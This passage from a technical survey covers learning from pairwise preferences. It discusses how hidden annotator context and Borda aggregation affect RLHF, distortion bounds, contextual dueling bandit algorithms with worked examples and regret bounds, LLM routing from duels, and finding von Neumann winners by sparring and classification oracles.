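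Payments are even harder to interpret when they come from different people. A student with little money may need information about financial aid more than anyone else and still offer less for it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which reduces the effect of wealth but also removes real differences in how much people care. In their theory, they avoid the issue by treating the developer's preferences as the only target.

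### One score for a divided population

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a comparison but is missing from the learner's input, usually the annotator's identity. In their example, the developer of a chatbot that helps students apply to college asks users which answers are more helpful. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on these comparisons learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and harms the others a great deal.

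*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses a population that we can use to put numbers on this story. Suppose 70% of users are high-income students and the rest are low-income students. When the grant is left out, each high-income student gains 1 point and each low-income student loses M points. Each student chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, and the learner fits one score to everyone's choices.

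| Cost to each low-income student (M) | Average effect of leaving the grant out | Duels won by leaving it out | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

With M = 10, high-income students choose the answer without the grant 73.1% of the time and low-income students almost never do, so that answer wins 0.7 × 0.731 = 51.2% of all duels. The harmful answer then gets the higher fitted score. Raising M from 10 to 100 makes the harm far worse but leaves the data practically unchanged, because low-income students already choose the other answer almost every time. At M = 10, the result would reverse if low-income students made up 32% of users instead of 30%.

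Aouad and colleagues show that, for linear scores and normally distributed features, the fitted weights are an average of people's weights in which more decisive people count for less. They conclude that, in the limit, the most decisive people have no influence on the fit. The table shows a weaker effect, in which low-income students keep their 30% share of the labels but, beyond a certain point, gain no more influence by caring more.

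When there are more than two answers, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, the average chance of winning against the other answers. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, in which every answer has its own score and the opponents all come from the same distribution:

1. As with the earlier fits to duels, an answer's predicted average chance of winning equals its actual average chance.
2. The predicted average rises with the answer's score and depends on nothing else about the answer.
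3. A higher fitted score therefore always goes with a higher actual average, which is the Borda count.

Much of this result goes back to Zermelo's work on paired comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply it to hidden context and explain that the score leaves out how much more people value one answer than another. If each person always picks the answer they value more, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in people's rankings. An answer that a student ranks first therefore contributes the same amount whether it is slightly useful or determines if the student can afford college.

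Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the fitted order matches the order of average values when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because people disagree much more about the grant than about other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can recover the order of average values for every population, even from unlimited comparisons.

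Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator as a remedy for a different set of populations. It chooses the scores that predict the most winners correctly, whereas maximum likelihood also fits the probabilities. The sign estimator recovers the order of average values if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real people, which did not assume symmetry, disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The method does not help in the grant example, where a large group gains a little and a smaller group loses a lot. The answer without the grant wins most duels, so the sign estimator chooses it too.

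Real scoring models have a further problem because they calculate all scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others showing that, with linear scores, the fitted model can rank two answers in the wrong order even if every annotator prefers the same one. The weights have to fit all the comparisons together, and a better fit elsewhere can outweigh the error on that pair.

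Giving more weight to strong preferences also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to a small group with the most extreme preferences. People could also exaggerate if they knew intensity counted. Under the Borda count, an annotator can already help a favourite answer by dishonestly voting against its closest rival in every comparison. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which people gain nothing by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences.

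A developer can at least look for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Annotators had judged half of the answer pairs in the dataset by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the models weren't told which criterion applied to which pair. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. The drop correctly indicated that the model was missing information that had affected the judgments.

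They then ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate, the lowest 1% of each predicted distribution. With this ranking, the version that divides scores into categories preferred harmful answers to safe ones 13.4% of the time on prompts designed to elicit harm, down from 32.1%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. An ordinary scoring model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time and judged helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy. The predicted distributions depend on the form the researchers assume, because win rates alone cannot distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

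### How much average value can be lost

In the grant example, the harm can be arbitrarily large because M can be. The earlier bounds on distortion, the factor by which a rule can fall short of the best average value, avoid this by restricting each person's values to between 0 and 1.

Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound with a population in which every duel is even. Let λ, the reliability of people's choices, be 5, and suppose about 2.5% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 97.5% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group chooses A almost every time, and everyone else leans slightly against it. The group sizes can be set so that A wins exactly half of its duels, and the other answers tie with one another. No amount of data can then distinguish A from the rest, although its average value is 0.025 and theirs is 0.0098. If there are many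 answers, a rule has little chance of finding A by guessing.

Gölz and colleagues consider this worst case reasonable. If someone picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, then λ is 4.6 and the von Neumann winner achieves at least 43% of the best average value.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one score and then trains a policy to maximise it. It can do much worse when the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the model before preference training. Following the proof, we can take λ = 10 and three answers.

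| Answer | Value to 99.98% of users | Value to the other 0.02% | Average value | Chance of beating C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0223% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0245% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

Suppose the dataset contains many comparisons with C and hardly any between A and B. B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher fitted score than A. If the reference policy almost never gives C, and training cannot move the policy far enough to change that, the trained policy will almost always give A or B. Training shifts it towards B, even though B's average value is 500 times lower than A's and A would beat B about 73% of the time in a direct comparison.

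In examples of this kind, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with λ. Gölz and colleagues prove that it can even be unlimited if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. A von Neumann winner chosen under the same restriction keeps its original guarantee, because it depends on how the feasible policies do against one another. The bad cases for RLHF require comparisons that differ greatly from what the reference policy would produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF is when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself.

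### Adding information to the choices

The lower bound applies to learners that see one winner per person and nothing else. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) adds the time each person takes to choose. The paper uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for the two options builds up at random until it reaches a threshold. The larger the difference in value, the faster the evidence tends to build up. If we ignore the times, the choices follow Bradley–Terry.

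In the grant example, a student who would lose 100 points chooses the same answer as a student who would lose 10, but on average about ten times as fast. Echenique and colleagues use each choice and the time it took to estimate the person's difference in value, and these estimates are correct on average. Averaging them over people then recovers the average difference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. If everyone has the same threshold, the distortion falls to 1, meaning no loss, as the data grow.

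They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the direction of people's average preferences, the method reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993–0.994 for choices alone. The improvement was consistent but small. Choosing between two long answers is also a different task, because annotators spend much of the time reading, and some are more cautious than others. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times often correlate with the score differences that models learn from comparisons, but standard datasets for training language models do not record response times.

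Another possibility is to ask each person for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify how preferences vary across the population. In the population where every duel was even, someone in the small group who picks A over one answer will almost certainly pick it over the next, while for everyone else the two results are close to independent coin tosses. This correlation reveals the small group, and it can't be observed with only one comparison per person.

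To benefit from this, the learner may have to choose an answer that most people vote against. Gölz and colleagues adjust the population slightly so that A narrowly loses every duel. They prove that the lower bound still holds for any rule that gives such a loser no more than an equal share of the probability, however many comparisons each person makes. Borda and the von Neumann winner satisfy this condition. A rule that maximises average value has to violate it, and some people would consider that unfair to the majority.

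If the learner knows which group a user belongs to, it can also give different groups different answers. The college chatbot could mention the grant only to students who might qualify. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to overlapping groups, such as low-income students and students from rural areas. Its algorithm keeps separate answer probabilities for each group and picks each user's answer at random from a weighted mixture of the probabilities for their groups. After each comparison, it updates the probabilities and weights for all the groups that include that user.

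As data accumulate, every group gets the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the policy is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and rarer groups need proportionally more data.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They measured the distortion for six overlapping groups and recorded the worst.

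| Method | Worst group, coffee ratings | Worst group, simulated ratings of chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| One von Neumann winner for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With the coffees, choosing at random was better for the worst-off group than either method that learned a single policy for everyone. Those methods raised the population average but lowered the average for several groups. In the main tests, people always chose the option they had rated higher. The theory gives no guarantee for this case, so the low distortion reflects these particular ratings. The researchers also picked the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data. The algorithm can protect only the groups that the developer lists in advance and can recognise when a user arrives.

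## How do score-based algorithms choose the next pair?

If hidden scores exist and duels follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons are enough to find the best action in every context. A learner with live users must also choose which two actions to compare each time. Showing two poor actions wastes the user's time, and a duel with a predictable winner gives the learner very little information.

### Average and weak regret

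Algorithms that fit hidden scores usually measure regret in units of score, not winning probability. If a\* is the best action in context x, a duel between a and b costs

average regret = r(x,a\*) − ½[r(x,a) + r(x,b)],

weak regret = r(x,a\*) − max{r(x,a), r(x,b)}.

Average regret suits interleaved search results because the user reads pages from both rankings. Weak regret suits a writing assistant that offers two drafts if the user keeps the better one and ignores the other. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) shows that, for a fixed set of actions with scores between 0 and 1, average regret is within a constant factor of regret based on winning probabilities.

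Weak regret is never larger than average regret, but Bengs and colleagues prove that it can grow just as fast in the worst case. If scores are linear in d features and the feature vectors have length at most 1, then for any learner there is a problem in which its weak regret over T rounds is at least of order √(dT). Saha and Gopalan prove the same order for average regret. Keeping a favourite in one position helps only after the learner has found the right favourite.

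### The common loop

Most of these algorithms repeat four steps:

1. When a context arrives, fit scores to all earlier duels by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set, which contains every score function that explains those duels almost as well as the best fit.
3. Choose a pair, using the fitted scores and the confidence set.
4. Observe the winner and add the duel to the data.

For linear scores, r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), a single matrix describes the shape of the confidence set. Let z_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two actions in the i-th duel, and let V = Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ. If z is the feature difference between two actions that the learner might compare next, the margin of error for their score difference is

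m(a,b) = η·√(zᵀV⁻¹z).

The multiplier η is large enough that the true difference very probably lies within the margin. Saha and Gopalan start with random duels so that V covers every direction and has an inverse.

### One round with two features

Suppose a search engine describes each ordering by two features: the number of news articles and the number of official pages in the top ten results. In 28 past duels between orderings that differed only by two news articles, the ordering with more news won 18. In seven past duels between orderings that differed only by two official pages, the one with more official pages won six.

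The maximum likelihood weights are ½·log(18/10) = 0.29 for each news article and ½·log 6 = 0.90 for each official page. V is diagonal, with entries 28 × 2² = 112 and 7 × 2² = 28. With η = 5, chosen for this example, the engine evaluates four candidate orderings as follows.

| Ordering | News articles | Official pages | Estimated score | Gap to A | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
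| A | 4 | 4 | 4.76 | – | – |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4.17 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2.97 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.11 |

A and B differ by z = (2, 0), so their margin is 5·√(2²/112) = 0.94. The same formula applied to their separate feature vectors gives margins of 4.23 for A's score and 3.90 for B's. The difference is much more certain than either score because A and B both have four official pages, so the poorly known weight on official pages cancels. For the same reason, a duel between A and B cannot improve the estimate of that weight. Uncertainty about the difference is therefore what matters when choosing a pair.

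B and C trail A by less than the margin of error, so either could still be the best ordering. D trails by more than the margin, so the engine can rule it out.

### Four ways to choose

The main selection rules would choose different pairs in this round. The regret columns assume that the estimated scores are correct.

| Rule | Pair | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative pair of plausible winners | B and C | 1.19 | 0.59 |
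| Leader and challenger | A and B | 0.29 | 0 |
| Joint choice | A and C | 0.90 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling | random, usually A and A | 0.13 on average | 0.01 on average |

MaxInP (Maximum-Informative-Pair), by Saha and Gopalan, keeps only the actions that could still be the best and plays the pair with the widest margin. B and C differ in both features, so their margin is 2.11, wider than either one's margin against A. The engine learns about both weights at once, but the user doesn't see A, which has the highest estimated score.

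CoLSTIM, an algorithm by Bengs and colleagues, adds random noise to the estimated scores and picks the action with the highest result as the leader. The challenger is the action that could beat the leader by the most, after allowing for the margin of error. Without the noise, A leads. B could be better than A by about 0.4 and C by only 0.1, so B is the challenger. This duel adds little regret, but it only improves the estimate of the weight on news articles, which is already the more accurate one.

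GINOP, by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, adds an uncertainty bonus to the sum of a pair's estimated scores. The bonus is the full width of the confidence interval, which is twice the margin. GINOP chooses A and C because their total is 4.76 + 2.97 + 3.78 = 11.5, and no other pair exceeds 11.4. If A wins this duel, the estimated gap between A and C rises to log 7 = 1.95 and the margin falls to 1.77, which rules C out. If C wins, the gap falls to log 3 = 1.10 and C remains plausible.

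Posterior sampling replaces the explicit bonus with randomness. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) independently draws two sets of weights from a distribution that favours weights consistent with earlier duels, then pairs the best action under one set with the best action under the other. In the example, A is best if both weights are positive, and B is best if only the weight on news articles is negative. Under a normal approximation, A is best in about 89% of draws, so 79% of rounds would pair an ordering with itself and provide no information.

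Li and colleagues add a "feel-good" term to encourage exploration. It favours weights that give high scores to the best actions in past contexts. The algorithm also worked well without this term in their simulations, although the proof relies on it.

### Speed and simulated performance

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. With 50 actions, MaxInP considers up to 1,225 pairs, whereas CoLSTIM goes through the list of actions twice. In simulations by Bengs and colleagues with 50 actions and ten features, CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds in total to choose pairs and MaxInP took 156–165 seconds, excluding the time to fit the scores. Posterior sampling can also handle a continuous range of actions, since each draw only requires finding the action that maximises one known function.

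Simulations have given conflicting results about which rule has the lowest regret. MaxInP beat its rivals in tests by Saha and Gopalan, but did only slightly better than random choice in tests by Bengs and colleagues, who set its parameters themselves. Li and colleagues found that posterior sampling had by far the lowest regret over 2,500 rounds with 32 actions, beating algorithms that included MaxPairUCB, which uses the same kind of joint rule as GINOP. Ben Yahmed and colleagues later found that GINOP beat posterior sampling, CoLSTIM and MaxInP over 2,000 rounds with 30 actions. In each case the winner was the researchers' own algorithm, so tuning and the choice of test problems may explain much of the difference in results.

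### Regret bounds for linear scores

The table gives upper bounds on average regret for d features and K actions per round, leaving out constants and most logarithms. Scores lie between −S and S, and κ is the curvature constant, which is large when some duels have nearly certain outcomes. (Several of the papers use κ for the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is 1/κ here.)

| Algorithm | Order of the bound |
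|---|---|
| MaxInP | κ·d·√T |
| CoLSTIM | κ·d·√T |
| Sta'D | κ·√(d·T·log K) |
| Posterior sampling (Li and colleagues) | e^S·d·√T |
| GINOP | d·√T + κ·d³ |

The factor e^S is roughly √κ. Sta'D, the second algorithm of Saha and Gopalan, sorts earlier duels into groups by how precise the estimates were at the time. Within each group, the outcomes are independent once the pairs are known, so the margins can be narrower. The improvement is modest with ten features and 50 actions, where √(d·log K) is 6.3 compared with 10 for d. Bengs and colleagues left Sta'D out of their experiments because algorithms of this type tend to do poorly in simulations.

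Saha and Gopalan prove their lower bound of order √(dT) by using a dueling algorithm to solve a linear reward bandit with Gumbel noise. Whenever the dueling algorithm chooses a pair, they play its two actions in consecutive rounds and return only which noisy reward was larger. Because the noise is Gumbel, these comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. The dueling algorithm's average regret over T duels is exactly half the reward bandit's regret over 2T rounds, so known lower bounds for reward bandits also apply to duels.

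Li and colleagues prove a higher lower bound, of order d·√T, for the case where the available feature vectors fill the whole unit ball. This is consistent with the Sta'D bound of order √(d·T·log K), because their proof needs the number of actions K to grow exponentially with d. That makes log K proportional to d, so the Sta'D bound is also of order d·√T.

### Moving κ out of the leading term

In MaxInP, η is proportional to κ. The proof treats every duel as uninformative as the most one-sided duel possible, so the margins must be wide enough for that case. If scores range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000, and poor actions stay plausible for a very long time.

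A good learner rarely needs one-sided duels. As it improves, both of its actions approach the best one, their scores become nearly equal, and the Bradley–Terry curve is at its steepest. Ben Yahmed and colleagues turn this observation into a proof for GINOP:

1. In each round, the average regret is at most the width of the confidence interval for the chosen pair.
2. If we multiply each width by the square root of the curve's slope at that pair, the sum over all rounds is of order d·√T, without κ.
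3. The slope is close to its maximum of 1/4 when both actions are nearly the best. It can be very small only if at least one action is much worse, and such rounds have high regret.
4. The squares of the widths add up to at most about κ·d³, apart from logarithms of T, so these bad rounds add a cost that hardly grows.

For more general classes of score functions, two measures of complexity replace d. The first is the effective number of different functions in the class. The second, the eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of duels in which a learner that has fitted all the earlier differences can still predict each new one wrongly.

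GINOP's setting has a fixed set of actions and no contexts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, obtain a similar result for contextual duels. "Saturation" is their term for duels whose winner is so predictable that the result says little about the scores. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, first takes the action a with the highest fitted score r₁(x,a). It then picks the comparator b, together with a score function r from the confidence set, that maximises

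r₁(x,b) + 2·[(r₁(x,a) − r₁(x,b)) − (r(x,a) − r(x,b))].

The first part favours a comparator that already looks good. The part in brackets is large when the true gap between a and b could be much smaller than the fitted gap. In the worked round, SI-CDB would choose A and C, the same pair as GINOP.

Zhang and colleagues group the rounds by how wrong the estimated score gaps are. Rounds with small errors produce the leading term of the regret, which grows only polynomially with the range of scores. The number of rounds with large errors can grow exponentially with that range, but only logarithmically with T.

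In GINOP's bound, the lower-order term, κ·d³, can be larger than the leading term, d·√T, for a long time. With ten features and scores from −5 to 5, κ·d³ is about 22 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, GINOP's bound becomes smaller than κ·d·√T after about 10,000 rounds, but d·√T does not exceed κ·d³ until about five trillion rounds. The loss in each round is at most 10 points, so for the first two million rounds the bound is larger than the greatest possible total loss. With scores from −1 to 1, the leading term becomes the larger one after about 900,000 rounds. The bound may be pessimistic, since GINOP did well within 2,000 rounds in simulations.

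### Are duels as efficient as rewards?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. For linear scores, they mean that the leading term of the regret is of order d·√T in both cases. This was not obvious, because preferences give the learner only one bit per round and earlier bounds were κ times larger.

Duels even have an advantage over some absolute labels. Suppose users instead gave a thumbs-up with probability σ(r). Actions with scores of 5 and 6 would both get a thumbs-up more than 99% of the time, so the learner could hardly tell them apart. In a duel between them, the action with a score of 6 would win 73% of the time.

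Even with equal growth rates, learning from duels can take many more labels than learning from ratings. In an earlier example with fairly precise ratings, about 24 ratings identified the better of two actions as reliably as 270 duels. These bounds leave out constant factors like this one. The result also assumes that Bradley–Terry is correct and that the true score function is in the class. For general classes, Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave open how to search for a pair efficiently. Direct rewards would also reveal absolute quality, which no number of duels can show.

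### Scores that are not linear

Kernel methods replace the linear assumption with the assumption that scores are smooth, meaning that actions with similar features have similar scores. In their regret bounds, the maximum information gain, γ, replaces the number of features. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite one kernel algorithm with a regret bound of order γ·κ²·√T and a later one, MR-LPF, that works in phases and removes the dependence on κ. MR-LPF was the only competing algorithm that matched GINOP in their simulations.

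Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, estimate the scores with a neural network. The leader is the action with the highest predicted score. The challenger is the action with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty bonus, or the highest value in a random draw. The guarantee requires the network's width to grow as a power of T and of several other quantities. They compute the uncertainty bonus almost as if this wide network were a linear model, with its gradients at the start of training as the features. The effective number of these features replaces d in the bound and must grow more slowly than √T for the bound to be useful. They tested the method only on synthetic problems.

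### Wrong, late and risky duels

The algorithms described so far assume that every label matches the user's real choice. When data are scarce, a few false labels can change the estimates a great deal. In the worked round, reversing one of the six wins for official pages would have cut the estimated gap between A and C from 1.79 to log(5/2) = 0.92. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Di and colleagues that gives regret guarantees for contextual duels even when some labels are corrupt.

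Labels may also arrive late or not at all. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each label arrives within M rounds with a known probability ρ. Its method counts a missing label as a loss for the first action, and corrects for this by weighting each win that arrives by 1/ρ. If the first action wins 60 of 100 duels and ρ is 0.8, about 48 of those wins arrive, and dividing 48 by 0.8 gives 60.

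For linear scores, the regret bound is of order (M/ρ)·κ·d·√T. With M = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the delay multiplies the bound by 12.5. If delays are unrelated to who wins, a learner could avoid the bias without the correction by leaving unlabelled duels out of the fit.

A company replacing a working system may not accept unlimited exploration. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) scores each action by its chance of beating the best action available. In every round, the running total of scores for the better of the two displayed actions must stay above a fraction 1 − α of the total for a trusted baseline. This constraint uses only score differences, so the learner can check it without knowing absolute quality.

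When the most informative pair might violate this constraint, the algorithm pairs the baseline with whichever plausible winner would be most informative. Showing the baseline twice would also be safe, but the learner would stop learning while it was still too uncertain to explore. For linear scores, Deb and colleagues prove that the constraint adds a term to regret that does not grow with T. In their simulations, algorithms without the constraint violated it in early rounds in nearly all settings. The method requires the baseline's score or bounds on it. The constraint applies only to the better of the two actions, so the method suits applications where weak regret is the right measure.

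### Choosing a language model for each query

*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies posterior sampling to a service with access to several language models. The query is the context, the models are the actions, and a user says which of two models gave the better answer. There may be no single model that is a good choice for every query. In MixInstruct, a dataset of 110,000 instructions with answers from 11 open models, the model that ranked first most often did so on only 21.22% of the examples.

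The difficulty was finding suitable features. The algorithm of Li and colleagues takes φ as given, so Chiang and colleagues first tried a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. In a simulation based on exam questions, regret kept rising at an almost constant rate, which means the router was hardly learning.

They then trained smaller embedding models to place queries of the same kind close together. For RouterBench, which stores about 405,000 answers from 11 models on seven benchmarks, they averaged the embeddings of five sample queries from each benchmark. They represented each language model by a weighted mixture of these averages, with more weight on the benchmarks where that model did well. They then multiplied this mixture by the query's embedding, element by element, to get the features.

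With these features, the regret curves flattened and ended below those for the OpenAI embeddings. Giving a language model weight only on benchmarks where it ranked in the top three worked better than using all of its results. The method also kept its advantage when the researchers added queries from a benchmark they had initially withheld. They ran 300 queries from five familiar benchmarks, then 420 queries that included 120 from the new one.

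The experiment is better evidence about the importance of features than about how well routing would work with real users. Chiang and colleagues simulated the RouterBench duels from the models' benchmark results and included those results among the features, so the router mainly had to recognise which benchmark a query came from. For MixInstruct, they built the hidden scores from ChatGPT's comparisons of the answers. They report regret only as curves, mostly averaged over five runs. Every duel requires answers from two models, but their regret measure excludes the cost of running the second one.

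## How can a policy be learned from duels without a hidden score?

A learner that fits hidden scores may settle on the wrong policy when preferences form cycles. A learner can instead look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised choice of policy that beats or ties every alternative. Finding one is difficult because the learner has only the results of duels and must often search among more policies than a computer could list.

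### Policy regret and best-response regret

Dudík and colleagues measure a learner against the best single policy over all T rounds. If the learner duels a_t and b_t in context x_t, and P_t is the hidden preference matrix in that round, then

policy regret = max_π Σ_t ½[P_t(π(x_t), a_t) + P_t(π(x_t), b_t)].

Saha and Krishnamurthy use a stricter benchmark, in which an opponent may choose a new reply c in every round:

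best-response regret = Σ_t max_c ½·E[P(c, a_t | x_t) + P(c, b_t | x_t)].

Here P(c, a | x) is the average value of entry (c, a) of the preference matrix in context x, and E is the average over the learner's random choice of actions. The opponent knows the learner's probabilities but not which actions the learner will draw.

In the earlier example with three equally common queries, each ordering is the favourite for one query, and the policy class contains only "always A", "always B" and "always C". A learner that ignores the query and draws both actions at random from the three orderings plays the von Neumann winner of this class, so its average policy regret is close to zero. But its best-response regret is 2/3 per round, because the opponent can pick the favourite for each query.

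Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that, with high probability, policy regret exceeds best-response regret by at most order √(T·log|Π|). An algorithm with low best-response regret therefore also has low policy regret against every finite policy class of moderate size, even if it never uses the class.

### Why the learner must randomise

Suppose the actions are rock, paper and scissors, and every duel follows the usual rules. If the opponent could see the learner's pair before replying, it could gain at least ½ per round. Against rock and paper, it would choose paper, which beats rock and ties paper, for an average gain of ½. Against two copies of rock, it would choose paper and gain 1. With such an opponent, any learner would have regret proportional to T.

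If the learner draws both actions independently, with probability 1/3 for each option, every reply has an expected outcome of zero. Best-response regret therefore averages over the learner's draw before taking the maximum over replies.

Varying the actions on a fixed schedule is not enough. A learner that plays rock against rock, then paper against paper, then scissors against scissors has no policy regret after each full cycle, because any fixed action wins once, loses once and ties once. But its best-response regret is 1 in every round, because an opponent can follow the same schedule one step ahead and win each time.

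### Sparring

A von Neumann winner is an optimal strategy in a two-player game, so one way to find it is to let two learners play that game. Dudík and colleagues run two copies of Exp4.P, an algorithm for contextual bandits with rewards. They credit Ailon and colleagues (2014) with suggesting this "sparring" approach for duels without contexts. In each round:

1. Both copies see the context. The row copy chooses action a and the column copy chooses action b.
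2. The two actions duel. The outcome r is 1 if a wins and −1 if b wins.
3. The row copy receives r as its reward, and the column copy receives −r.

Each copy keeps a weight for every policy and tends to choose actions that highly weighted policies recommend. After each round, it adjusts the weights of the policies that recommended its action.

Many bandit algorithms assume that an action's average reward stays the same. That assumption fails here because an action that beats the column copy now may lose to it later, after the column copy has improved. Exp4.P works even if an adversary chooses the rewards, so it can be used against an opponent that learns.

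To see why sparring works, let G be the row copy's total reward over T rounds, and let R be the most by which either copy can fall short of the best fixed policy. If we ignore luck in individual duels, which adds a term of the same order as R, the proof has three steps:

1. The row copy does almost as well as any policy π would have done against the same opponents, so Σ_t P_t(π(x_t), b_t) ≤ G + R.
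2. The column copy's total reward is −G, so by the same argument Σ_t P_t(π(x_t), a_t) ≤ −G + R.
3. When we add these two inequalities, G cancels. Dividing by two shows that the policy regret is at most R.

The same inequalities show that averaging the row copy's probabilities over m rounds gives an approximate von Neumann winner. Because the value of the game is zero, some policy must at least tie with the average of the column copy's probabilities over those rounds. The first step then implies that G is at least −R. By the second step, no fixed policy could have gained more than 2R in total against the row copy, so no policy beats the row copy's averaged mixture by more than 2R/m per duel on average.

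For Exp4.P, R is of order √(K·T·ln|Π|), where K is the number of actions. The resulting policy regret bound,

√(K·T·ln|Π|),

requires no transitivity and no model of preferences. It holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preference matrices.

The drawback is storage. Suppose a policy is a decision tree that applies three yes-or-no tests to a query, chosen from a list of 20, and then shows one of three orderings. A tree has seven places for tests and eight for orderings, so there are 20⁷ × 3⁸, or about 8.4 trillion, possible trees. The logarithm of that is only 30, so the regret bound remains useful. But at eight bytes per weight, the two copies would need about 134 terabytes of memory, and updating the weights after every duel would be impractical.

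### Turning duels into a classification problem

Decision trees are trained without listing every possible tree. Dudík and colleagues similarly avoid listing every policy by assuming access to a classification oracle, a routine that takes a list of contexts with a loss for each action and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. Ordinary classification software does this approximately. They then need to express the search for a von Neumann winner as a series of these classification problems.

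The learner starts by exploring for m rounds, choosing both actions uniformly at random. There are K² ordered pairs, so each has probability 1/K². After a duel between a and b with outcome r, the learner estimates the whole preference matrix for that round:

P̂(a, b) = K²·r, with every other entry set to zero.

A single estimate is nearly always far from the truth, but the average is correct. With three orderings, K² is 9. Suppose newest beats most visited 60% of the time for the query "election results", so the true entry is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The learner tests this ordered pair in one round out of nine. In those rounds, the estimate is 9 with probability 0.6 and −9 with probability 0.4. In all other rounds it is zero. The average is

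(1/9) × (0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 9) = 0.2.

The variance of this estimate is about 9, compared with less than 1 for the outcome of a direct duel. With 20 actions, the learner would test a given ordered pair once in 400 rounds, and the variance could be as high as 400.

One set of random duels can evaluate every pair of policies. To estimate how often policy π beats policy ρ, the learner averages P̂(π(x), ρ(x)) over the m rounds. A round contributes only if the duelled actions match the choices of π and ρ. With high probability, the estimates for all pairs are simultaneously accurate to within order K·√(ln|Π|/m).

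For 8.4 trillion trees, the table of estimates would have about 7 × 10²⁵ entries. Dudík and colleagues avoid writing it down by describing each policy only by its choices in the m exploration rounds. Suppose there were just two rounds, and a policy would have shown newest in one and closest match in the other. With the orderings listed as newest, most visited and closest match, its description is

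v = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)/√2.

In general, v has m·K entries. A matrix B holds each round's estimates P̂ in a block on its diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. The estimated result of a match between π and ρ is then v_πᵀ·B·v_ρ. This "compact game" has the same solution as the full table, but B has only m non-zero entries, one for each duel.

The players in the compact game may use any mixture of the policies' descriptions. Dudík and colleagues give two ways to solve it:

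- **SparringFPL** lets two players take turns on the stored data. Each works out how every choice would have fared against the opponent's earlier policies, adds random noise, and calls the oracle to find the best policy. The final answer is an equal mixture of all the row player's policies.
- **ProjectedGD** keeps one mixture and uses the oracle to find the policy that does best against it. It then shifts the mixture a little to counter that policy, and uses more oracle calls to bring the result back within the range of possible mixtures.

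Once exploration ends, the learner draws both actions from the mixture. More exploration gives a better mixture but costs up to 1 unit of regret per round. Apart from constants, the total is

m + T·K·√(ln|Π|/m).

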